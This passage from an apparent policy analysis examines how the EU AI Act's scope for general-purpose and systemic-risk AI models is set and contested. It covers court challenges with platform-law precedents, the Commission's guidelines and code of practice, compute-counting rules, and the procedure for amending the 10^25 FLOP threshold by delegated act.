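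Designation also seems to have been a low priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document listed the criteria for designating models among the rules it had de-prioritised. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that some concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The requests were about whether providers were complying with their duties, not whether their models belonged in the stricter class.

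### Challenging a decision in court

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provider can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul a Commission decision. The provider must file within two months of being notified of the decision, plus a standard ten days that the court's rules add for distance. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, used roughly all of this time when it filed a challenge on 16 November 2023 to a decision of 5 September. Either side can appeal the General Court's judgment to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

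The provider needs a Commission decision to challenge in court. The presumption applies automatically when a model crosses the threshold, so the Commission may not have made any decision about that model. The provider can obtain one by submitting arguments against the classification, and if the Commission rejects those arguments, the provider can challenge the rejection in court.

A company has standing, meaning the right to sue, to challenge a Commission decision addressed to it. Anyone else generally must show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, a test that competitors sometimes meet and campaign groups rarely do. The browser company Opera, for instance, challenged the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge under the EU's platform rules in the General Court, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* notes. Groups without standing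 may still be able to intervene in support of one side. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2025) intervened for the Commission when Amazon challenged its designation.

Judges decide for themselves what the law means, including the meaning of "high-impact capabilities". They defer more to the Commission when it makes a complex technical assessment, and usually look for a manifest error. The Court of Justice held in *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, that even then judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant information, and can support the Commission's conclusions.

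The company with the model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a strong claim if the Commission had misread the model's benchmark scores or ignored an important test. Its claim would be weaker if the Commission had examined all the evidence and concluded that a 35-point gap on those tasks was not enough. The court could annul the decision but could not itself classify the model. The Commission would have to reconsider, and might reach the same conclusion with better reasons.

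Going to court does not suspend the stricter duties. A provider can apply for interim measures, but it must show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. ByteDance applied for such measures and was refused.

### Three precedents from platform law

No EU court appears to have ruled on the classification of an AI model, but the General Court has ruled on similar designations of online platforms. The closest case is ByteDance's challenge under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Like the AI Act, the DMA combines general criteria with numerical presumptions that a company may try to rebut.

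*Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) records that ByteDance did not dispute that its market value was above €75 billion or that TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, well over the threshold of 45 million. ByteDance argued instead that these figures were misleading, because most of its value came from China and its EU revenue was low. It also said that TikTok was a challenger, because Meta and Alphabet had successfully copied its short videos, and that TikTok's users were on other social networks too.

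The Commission rejected these arguments without opening a full investigation, and the General Court dismissed ByteDance's case in July 2024. The court held that the company had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions were in doubt. It found that the Commission had been wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low EU revenue as irrelevant, because a company could use such evidence to show that it had only a limited presence in the EU. But ByteDance had not shown that anything prevented it from using its global wealth to strengthen its position there. The court also said that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had quickly consolidated its position (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*).

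ByteDance also complained that the Commission had not given it a proper hearing. The two had met four times before the notification, and the Commission sent its preliminary views afterwards. The General Court accepted that the Commission had failed to tell ByteDance about its finding that the company had an "ecosystem" of connected services. The court did not annul the decision, because the Commission's other reasons were enough to support it.

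ByteDance appealed in September 2024, and the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice heard the case in May 2026. The company argued that it should only have to produce enough evidence to cast doubt on the presumption, and that a full investigation should then settle whether it was a gatekeeper. In October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the court to dismiss the appeal. *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reported that judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases. The Straits Times, which published the article, expected a ruling in the coming months.

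Other companies have successfully rebutted the DMA's presumptions. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser outright. The Commission also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service after investigating them.

The retailer Zalando disputed how the Commission counted its users for the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. Zalando sells its own goods and also lets other sellers use its site, and the General Court agreed that only the second activity made it an online platform. The Commission had counted more than 83 million users, whereas Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million. The court ruled for the Commission in September 2025. Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reported that the Commission could treat all users as having seen other sellers' products because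 Zalando could not tell which of them had. The court also rejected Zalando's claims that the rules were too uncertain, treated companies unequally and were disproportionate.

Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act itself, arguing that the duties on very large platforms violated several of the company's fundamental rights. In November 2025 the General Court held that the Act could interfere with those rights but that the interference was justified. Amazon still insisted that its store posed no systemic risk because it sold goods and did not spread opinions, according to eucrim's *GC*.

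Zalando said it would appeal, complaining that the judgment had left the method for counting users unclear, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025). Amazon also said it would appeal, according to SpaceDaily's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

### What carries over to AI models

In the ByteDance judgment, the General Court refused to consider rebuttal evidence that the company had not already given to the Commission. Under the same rule, an AI provider would take a risk by saving its best evidence for court. The rule would be harder on an AI provider than on a platform, because a platform knows its user numbers when it notifies, while a provider that notifies before training can only forecast what its model will be able to do.

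Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling* explains that the court also allowed the Commission to disregard ByteDance's arguments about the DMA's policy aims, because they were irrelevant to whether TikTok met the criteria. An AI provider could expect a similar response if it argued that compute is a poor measure of capability in general. It would do better to show that its own training run had used a lot of compute inefficiently and produced a weak model.

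Zalando's defeat suggests that providers should keep detailed records. If a provider could not separate the computation that counts as training from the rest, the Commission might count all of it, with the Zalando case as precedent.

The retailers' cases are a weaker guide to disputes over whether a model poses systemic risk. The Digital Services Act does not let a platform with more than 45 million users avoid the stricter duties by proving that it is harmless. The AI Act has a procedure for this, so an AI provider could properly make the kind of argument about its model that did not help Amazon or Zalando.

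It is less clear how convincing that argument would have to be. The General Court based its high standard of proof for ByteDance on two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally", but the European Commission says in its guidelines that it will apply the stricter wording and ask whether a provider has "manifestly" called the presumption into question. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, so a provider could argue that the Commission was demanding more than the Act requires. The Commission could reply that "exceptionally" and the duty to substantiate the arguments already imply a high standard. The Court of Justice's judgment in the ByteDance appeal may help settle this, although it concerns a different law.

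The two laws also differ in when their duties begin. A platform becomes a gatekeeper only when the Commission designates it, and it then has six months to comply. An AI provider may owe the stricter duties before the Commission has considered its arguments.

The courts are also slow. The General Court took eight months to decide ByteDance's case under an expedited procedure, and the appeal was still pending more than two years after the company filed it. TikTok remained a major platform throughout, but an AI model could be obsolete long before its provider won.

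### Why one decision does not change the threshold

If the Commission accepts the arguments about the model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it exempts only that model from the stricter duties. The threshold in Article 51 stays at 10^25, and the next provider to cross it must still notify the Commission and prove its own case. To change the threshold for everyone, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act.

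A series of similar decisions could weaken the presumption in practice. If the Commission had released several models trained with about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the class, another provider could argue that equal treatment required the Commission to release its comparable model too. But the comparison would depend on the models' capabilities as well as their compute, and the provider would need to know about the earlier decisions. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that remain in the class, but not its reasons for releasing others.

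A court could have a wider effect by interpreting "high-impact capabilities", since the Commission would have to follow that interpretation in later cases. A provider could also argue, as Amazon did about the Digital Services Act, that the provision behind the decision is unlawful. If it won, the court would refuse to apply the presumption in that case, and the Commission could hardly keep relying on it against other providers. Even then, the court could not set a new threshold, such as 10^26 instead of 10^25.

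## Settling scope through guidelines and codes of practice

A successful rebuttal frees one model from the stricter duties, while the Commission's general guidance on the AI Act affects hundreds of models at once. Its main texts, both from July 2025, are guidelines on general-purpose models that explain which companies the rules cover and a code of practice that describes how those companies can comply. Neither is binding, and neither needed a vote in the European Parliament or the Council.

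### How the line moved from 10^22 to 10^23

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do and sets no numerical threshold. A recital comes closest to setting one by describing models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on "a large amount of data". In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office tried to turn this into a compute figure. Its working paper *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed presuming that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and had taken more than 10^22 FLOP to train. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that its model could only transcribe speech.

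The consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May. Hundreds of stakeholders responded, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and a pool of experts set up by the Joint Research Centre also advised the Commission. Member state representatives saw a version on 30 June. The Commission published the final text, with a compute threshold of 10^23, on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties began.

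The European Commission explained the change in a footnote. Academic groups or non-profits had trained several of the models behind the lower figure only for research, and the Commission decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The final text relies on eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which were trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6ND formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion, so the Commission in effect raised the threshold for "a large amount of data" tenfold.

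At the price Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^22 operations would cost about $7,000 and one of 10^23 about $70,000. The change therefore spared some very small developers, but the higher threshold still covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might reach it.

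The Commission also softened the test. The working paper presumed that models above the threshold were general-purpose and that those below it were not. The guidelines call 10^23 an "indicative criterion" and allow exceptions in both directions. They are broader in one respect, because they count speech as language, whereas a model trained only on speech would have fallen outside the April presumption.

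| Question | Working paper, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When is a model general-purpose? | Presumed above 10^22 FLOP if it generates text or images | Indicated above 10^23 FLOP if it generates language, or images or video from text |
| When does modifying another company's model make a company a provider? | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties | Above a third of the original model's training compute |
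| When do a provider's own changes create a new model? | Above the same two figures, or after a new large pre-training run | Only after a new large pre-training run |
| How accurate must a compute estimate be? | Approximations that change the result by less than 5 percent presumed valid | Within 30 percent overall |

### Which computation counts

The guidelines also clarify the phrase "cumulative amount of computation", which had left open whether a developer must count the compute an older model uses to write training text for a new one. The Commission says the developer must count it, even for text that the developer generates and then throws away. The developer must also count any computation that directly updates the model's parameters, so reinforcement learning counts toward the total.

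The Commission also does not require a developer to count the computation used for safety tests, for failed experiments that produced only lessons for its staff, or for training a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Nor must the developer count the computation used to train a larger model that it distils into a smaller one.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^24 to generate training text with an older model. The older model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but that training does not count towards the new model's total. The total is therefore 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold for systemic risk.

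The guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. If the developer put its generated text online, the total could fall to 9.5 × 10^24, and the model would drop below the threshold without any change to the model itself. The Commission excludes this compute because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason is sensible for text a developer finds on the web but much less so for text it generated itself, and the guidelines do not expressly address developers that publish their own generated text.

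The 30 percent margin also leaves some cases unclear. In the earlier example of an application dispute, the developer estimated 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission 1.03 × 10^25. These differ by about 7 percent, so the guidelines would accept the developer's estimate even though it wrongly put the model below the threshold. The developer would still have to document its method.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

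Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a model provider itself. Under the Commission's test, it does so if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the short formula, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company would have to train the model on roughly 5.2 trillion more tokens to use that much. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of one percent of the original compute.

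Under the working paper, by contrast, the company would have become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or after training on 1.4 billion tokens. Its duties would have covered only the modification, but it would have needed documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The July text made the limit for this model almost 4,000 times higher.

The Commission defends the relative test as equal treatment. Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so anyone modifying a large model would reach a fixed limit sooner. The Commission expects few companies to meet the criterion at present. A company that meets it by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the stricter duties and must notify the Commission.

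Some developers keep their training compute secret. If the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model

The fallback can be much stricter than the main test. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the fallback limit would be about a quarter of the usual one. For a model trained on 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, the limit would fall from 2 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of the usual limit. A developer that publishes its compute, or enough details to estimate it, therefore gives its customers more freedom to modify the model.

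The July text may also have opened a gap. Suppose one company trains a model on 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the working paper, the second company would have been presumed to be the provider of a systemic-risk model if it could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The guidelines have no equivalent rule, and the added compute falls short of their criterion for a significant change, which is one third of the original compute. The first company's total stays below the threshold, so possibly neither company has the stricter duties. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change was significant. It could also designate the model based on its capabilities.

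### The code of practice

The guidelines determine who is covered. The Act describes the duties, such as assessing and mitigating systemic risks, in broad terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns them into specific measures. Independent experts drafted the code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders according to the AI Office. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

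Early drafts required every company with a systemic-risk model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of further risks for companies to consider, while still requiring them to assess risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Civil society groups criticised the change as a retreat on fundamental rights.

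Campaigners also objected to how the experts ran the consultation. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that large model developers had attended separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while most other participants had far less direct contact with them. The AI Office had announced these workshops at the outset. It justified them by saying that the code would be addressed mainly to model providers, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants.

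The other participants could read the companies' arguments in the minutes, but could not respond during the meetings. The complaint is good evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that this access changed the text. Companies and campaigners also sent written comments, and the experts might have made the same changes after reading those.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may treat their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that does not sign must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

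Signing the code does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. Under the Act, only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. These are detailed technical norms written by European standards bodies, and the code is a temporary substitute for them. The Commission can give the code general validity across the Union through an implementing act, a binding measure on which member-state representatives vote.

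Meta refused to sign the code of practice, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second objection is close to a framework dispute, because it implies that the experts imposed duties that the legislature had not. By refusing, Meta lost the easier way of showing compliance, but the Act still applies to it.

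Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially on copyright. Under the guidelines, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing with respect to that chapter's duties. So xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

### New readings in 2026

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines or the code by early December 2026. The AI Office has instead been explaining what existing parts of the code require. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the correct year is probably 2025.

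The EU's AI Office settles scope partly in a Signatory Taskforce, where it meets the companies that have signed the code of practice. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reported that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office said analysis of how people use a model can form part of monitoring after release and help assess systemic risk. The Office also said that companies could rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Such clauses typically judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available.

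About six weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some of the requests asked about monitoring after release, so companies in the taskforce had heard the regulator's view on that subject shortly before.

In October the European Commission's digital department published a report on one commitment in the code, about who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. That report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the commitment's wording, context and purpose, much as a court would interpret a statute, and ends with a checklist. A company may now have to consult a report interpreting a voluntary code to learn how to show that it complies with a binding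 law.

### Challenging a text that binds nobody

The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a company that disagrees with the guidelines will find it hard to challenge them directly in court. Article 263 of the Treaty allows actions against acts intended to have legal effects, and it expressly excludes recommendations and opinions.

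The leading case is *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P). In 2014 the Commission recommended ways to protect people who gamble online. Belgium argued that the Commission had no power to do this and was in effect harmonising national gambling law. In 2018 the Court of Justice confirmed that Belgium's action was inadmissible, because the text was a genuine recommendation in its wording, content and purpose. The Court would review a recommendation only if it was in substance a binding act.

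Advocate General Michal Bobek had advised the court to go further and review recommendations that a reasonable addressee would feel pressed to follow. His approach would help a company that objects to the 10^23 criterion, since the body that wrote the guidelines can also fine the company. The company would probably fail the test the court adopted, because the guidelines are expressly non-binding, allow exceptions and provide for an assessment of each case.

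An older judgment, *Grimaldi* (1989), provides an indirect route to review of non-binding EU acts. Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, relied on Commission recommendations to seek compensation for a hand disease missing from the Belgian list of occupational diseases. The Court of Justice held that recommendations do not give people enforceable rights, but that national courts must take them into consideration. It also held that a national court can ask it to rule on the interpretation or validity of any act of the EU institutions, including a non-binding one.

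*Grimaldi* is less useful for general-purpose models than in other fields, because only the Commission enforces the rules on these models and few cases will start in national courts. One might start if two companies disagreed over which of them was the provider under a contract, and the national court could then refer the question. More often, a company will have to wait for a Commission decision, such as a fine, and challenge it in the General Court. The judges could disregard the one-third rule if they thought it rested on a misreading of the Act.

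The guidelines constrain the Commission more than they constrain companies. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not depart from its published rules in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with principles such as equal treatment. A company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens could rely on that ruling if the Commission treated it as a provider contrary to the guidelines.

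Critics who think the guidelines are too lenient are in a much weaker position. If the Commission leaves a company alone because its model is below 10^23 FLOP, there is usually no decision to challenge, and a campaign group would rarely have standing anyway.

### Policy without a vote

Some people object to settling such questions in guidelines because the indirect routes leave the Commission so much freedom. Parliament or the Council can block a change to the 10^25 threshold, but neither could have stopped the Commission from raising the figure for general-purpose models tenfold in less than three months.

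There are good reasons for this arrangement. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the law, and somebody has to decide what "a large amount of data" means. Without a published figure, officials would still have to set a threshold, but companies would learn what it was only when the Commission contacted them. The Commission also consulted the public and showed the text to member states. It can correct a guideline far faster than the legislature can amend a law.

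This defence is most convincing on technical questions, such as whether failed experiments count as training. It is less convincing where the Commission chose whom to regulate. The Commission dropped research models from its examples because it considered them unrepresentative of models that "should be in scope", and it wanted a modification test that would not discourage work on smaller models. Both aims are reasonable, but legislators usually make such choices. However, Parliament and the Council left the definition open when they passed the Act, and they can still amend it if they dislike the Commission's decisions.

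Members of the European Parliament can also press the Commission from outside this procedure. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to the European Council from two members, civil society groups and researchers. The signatories asked for full enforcement of the Act and the code, and for the EU to develop its own means of checking what companies declare about their compute.

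The Commission has committed to reviewing the guidelines when experience, technology or court judgments make it necessary, and it may then amend or withdraw them. It has set no date for a review. It encourages companies, researchers and civil society to respond to any future consultation, but the guidelines give them no right to demand one.

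## Changing the EU threshold by delegated act

The Commission raised its figure for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 by revising its own draft guidelines. But Parliament and the Council wrote the 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models into Article 51 of the AI Act, so the Commission can change it only by adopting a delegated act. A delegated act is as binding as the law it amends but can take effect within months. The Commission may make only the kinds of change that Parliament and the Council authorised in advance.

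### What the Commission may amend alone

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to authorise the Commission to supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements" through delegated acts. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power, and Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to change the threshold by delegated act. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The text gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of progress. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold,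 while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because developers use more operations to train the leading models as operations become cheaper.

EU law also distinguishes between amending a law and supplementing it. The Commission had been given the power to add detail to the funding priorities in a law on transport and energy networks, and did so by inserting text into the law's annex. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled the change because a power to supplement a law does not include altering its text. Under Article 51(3), then, the Commission may replace the number 10^25 but may only add to the benchmarks and indicators.

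The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission must first consult experts chosen by each member state, although it does not need their approval. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. If the Commission adopted an act on 1 March 2027, the new threshold could apply from June, or from September after an extension. It could apply sooner if both institutions said early on that they would not object.

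Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject the whole act. If most members of Parliament would accept 3 × 10^25 but the Commission has chosen 10^26, they have to choose between 10^26 and the existing threshold.

Objections also need unusually large majorities. In Parliament, an objection needs the votes of a majority of all members, or 361 of 720, so absent members in effect count in the Commission's favour. In the Council, at least 20 of the 27 member states must object, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An objection failed in 2022, after the Commission used a delegated act to classify some gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments. In Parliament, 278 members voted to object and 328 voted against, while an objection needed 353. Austria then challenged the act in the General Court, which dismissed the case in September 2025.

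Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless either institution objects at least three months before the term ends. Revocation does not affect delegated acts already in force, so if the Commission had already raised the threshold to 10^26, it would stay there until the legislators amended the Act.

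### Could the Commission replace compute?

Changing the number would not satisfy critics who want a different measure. A delegated act could introduce one only if the wording of Article 51(3) allows it and the change does not alter an essential element of the Act.

The Court of Justice explained that bar in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had used a power similar to today's delegated acts to adopt rules on stopping ships and detaining people. The Court annulled the rules because they required political choices between conflicting interests, and because powers that interfere so far with fundamental rights need the legislature's involvement.

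The legal test for a systemic-risk model is whether it has high-impact capabilities, and compute is only evidence of them. Supporters of replacing compute could therefore argue that if benchmark scores became better evidence, the Commission could adopt them without changing what the legislators wanted to regulate.

This argument has some force, but the wording of Article 51(3) counts against it. The article allows the Commission to amend "thresholds", and a benchmark score is a different measure with its own threshold. The presumption also determines who has to prove what, and the legislators attached it only to compute. A court could therefore annul the act for exceeding the Commission's authorisation without deciding whether compute is an essential element.

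The bar on changing a law's essential elements by delegated act would be a clearer obstacle to regulating companies by their research spending. Regulating them this way would make the rules apply to companies instead of models, and would require a choice between the interests of large and small developers that the legislators have never made.

| Change | Could a delegated act under Article 51(3) make it? |
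|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26, or lower it | Yes, if the state of the art makes it necessary |
| Add benchmarks that help to identify high-impact capabilities | Yes |
| Tie the threshold to the largest known training run | Possibly, but the number would then change without a new chance to object |
| Presume high-impact capabilities from a benchmark score instead of compute | Doubtful |
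| Apply the stricter duties to companies with large research budgets | Almost certainly not |
| Abolish the systemic-risk class | No |

A change to the number could also exceed the Commission's powers. If the Commission set the threshold at 10^30, far above the compute used to train any existing model, the presumption would remain in the law but apply to none of them. A court could find that the number did not reflect the state of the art, or that the Commission had in effect repealed a provision it was only allowed to update.

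The Commission has another way to use measures other than compute. Article 52(4) lets it amend, by delegated act, the criteria in Annex XIII for designating individual models. It could add detail on a model's autonomy, for example, but would still have to designate each model separately.

### The dispute over 10^25

Pressure to raise the threshold was public before the duties began. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (30 July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans at the 18 September meeting of the AI Board, which represents them. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who often warns about the dangers of AI, supported combining a revised threshold with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already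 allows rebuttals, so they presumably wanted a stronger or clearer version.

The Commission preferred to keep the change separate from its wider plan to simplify EU digital law. That was sensible if it wanted a quick result, because a delegated act that changes one number is much easier to pass than a package that Parliament and the Council can rewrite.

No quick result followed. The Commission's summary of an AI Board meeting that autumn, reprinted by the transport technology association ERTICO, mentions an update on the first months of the rules for general-purpose models. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities in an internal Commission note that MLex had seen. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming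 test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. He expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months.

As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25. Legislators amended other parts of the Act in July, including the list of delegated powers in Article 97, but left Article 51 unchanged. No draft delegated act on the threshold appears to have become public. The AI Board met again on 18 November. The Commission's account of that meeting, as Uuk relays it, covers industrial AI, autonomous vehicle testing and a review of technological developments, but does not mention a new threshold.

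The Commission has not publicly explained the delay, but several causes are plausible. It gained its enforcement powers only in August, and incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems dominated the months around that date. Relaxing the rules for advanced models would have been awkward at such a time.

### How far the threshold would have to move

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The study does not represent the Commission's position, but the Centre organised it to help implement this part of the Act.

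Their aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models makes the threshold a moving target. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. To keep the same position relative to them, the threshold would have to grow equally fast:

- over one year, by a factor of 4 to 5
- over two years, by a factor of 16 to 25
- over three years, by a factor of 64 to 125

Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023. If the threshold of 10^25 rose at these rates for three years, it would reach between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27, well above the American figure of 10^26. The tenfold increase that Erben and colleagues recommend would offset only about 17 to 20 months of growth.

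The calculation assumes steady growth and uses the largest training runs as the standard, but the best models have not always been the largest. Epoch AI found that most of the best models after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4 did. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, as outside estimates suggest, most of those later models used less than about 6 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of them, and one of 6.4 × 10^26 would have missed them all. Regulators should therefore check which models a higher threshold would cover before they apply the growth rate.

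Erben and colleagues describe three ways to keep the threshold up to date. The first is a dynamic threshold that follows the frontier automatically, for example at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A company that then announced a run of 10^27 would double the threshold to 10^26 for all its competitors. Companies could time such announcements to influence the law, and developers would find it harder to plan. The formula would also not account for better algorithms.

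Another option is to review the threshold at fixed intervals, after consulting companies and technical experts. Developers would know when to expect a change, but they could also schedule their training runs around the reviews. If training compute grows fourfold each year, the threshold would have to double every six months to keep pace. An objection period can last six months, so a new threshold might be only half the level needed by the time it took effect.

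Under the third method, which the study tentatively favours, a permanent expert body would assess the threshold continuously. It could react to a sudden breakthrough and would build up knowledge that a temporary committee would lack. It would also cost more, and companies would have less warning of changes. The study's summary combines elements of the last two methods, with reviews twice a year and an optional extra one when something important happens.

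Article 51(3) fits the second and third methods well. The AI Office or the scientific panel could do the assessment, and the Commission could turn the result into a delegated act. A dynamic formula is legally riskier, because Parliament and the Council could object to the formula once but not to the thresholds it later produced.

### How many models, and how many staff?

Nobody seems to know how many models the threshold will cover. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across those dates, their estimates range from 25 to 2,007, a roughly 80-fold difference that makes them of little use to the Commission in deciding how many people to hire.

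The available counts are closer to the low end. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) cites a figure of about 25 models above the threshold in 2025, all from private companies. Bertuzzi later expected tens more to cross it soon, which would bring the total to perhaps 50 or 100. Outsiders cannot check these figures without an official list.

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Dividing them among the possible numbers of models gives a rough idea of the problem:

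| Models covered | Source of the number | Evaluation staff per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | Aim of Erben and colleagues | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 25 | Count in Carey; lowest forecast | 1.4 |
| 2,007 | Highest forecast | 0.02, or one person for 56 models |

The comparison overstates the workload because the Act makes providers evaluate their own models, the Commission can choose which models to examine, and one provider may have several similar models. But it leaves out the incidents and requests for information that the same officials have to handle. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

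Outside experts also provide some help. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reported that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its lead scientific adviser, to work with the scientific panel. However, Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* in October that criticism of the Commission's resources continued.

With perhaps 50 to 100 models, a team of this size could closely follow only the most important ones. This is a reason to raise the threshold, but it is equally a reason to hire more staff. It may also be a weak legal argument, because Article 51(3) allows changes that are necessary to reflect the state of the art, and neither a shortage of officials nor the French and German wish to help local companies is part of that. The Commission may consider both, but it would have to justify a new threshold with evidence about the models.

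### The case against a higher threshold

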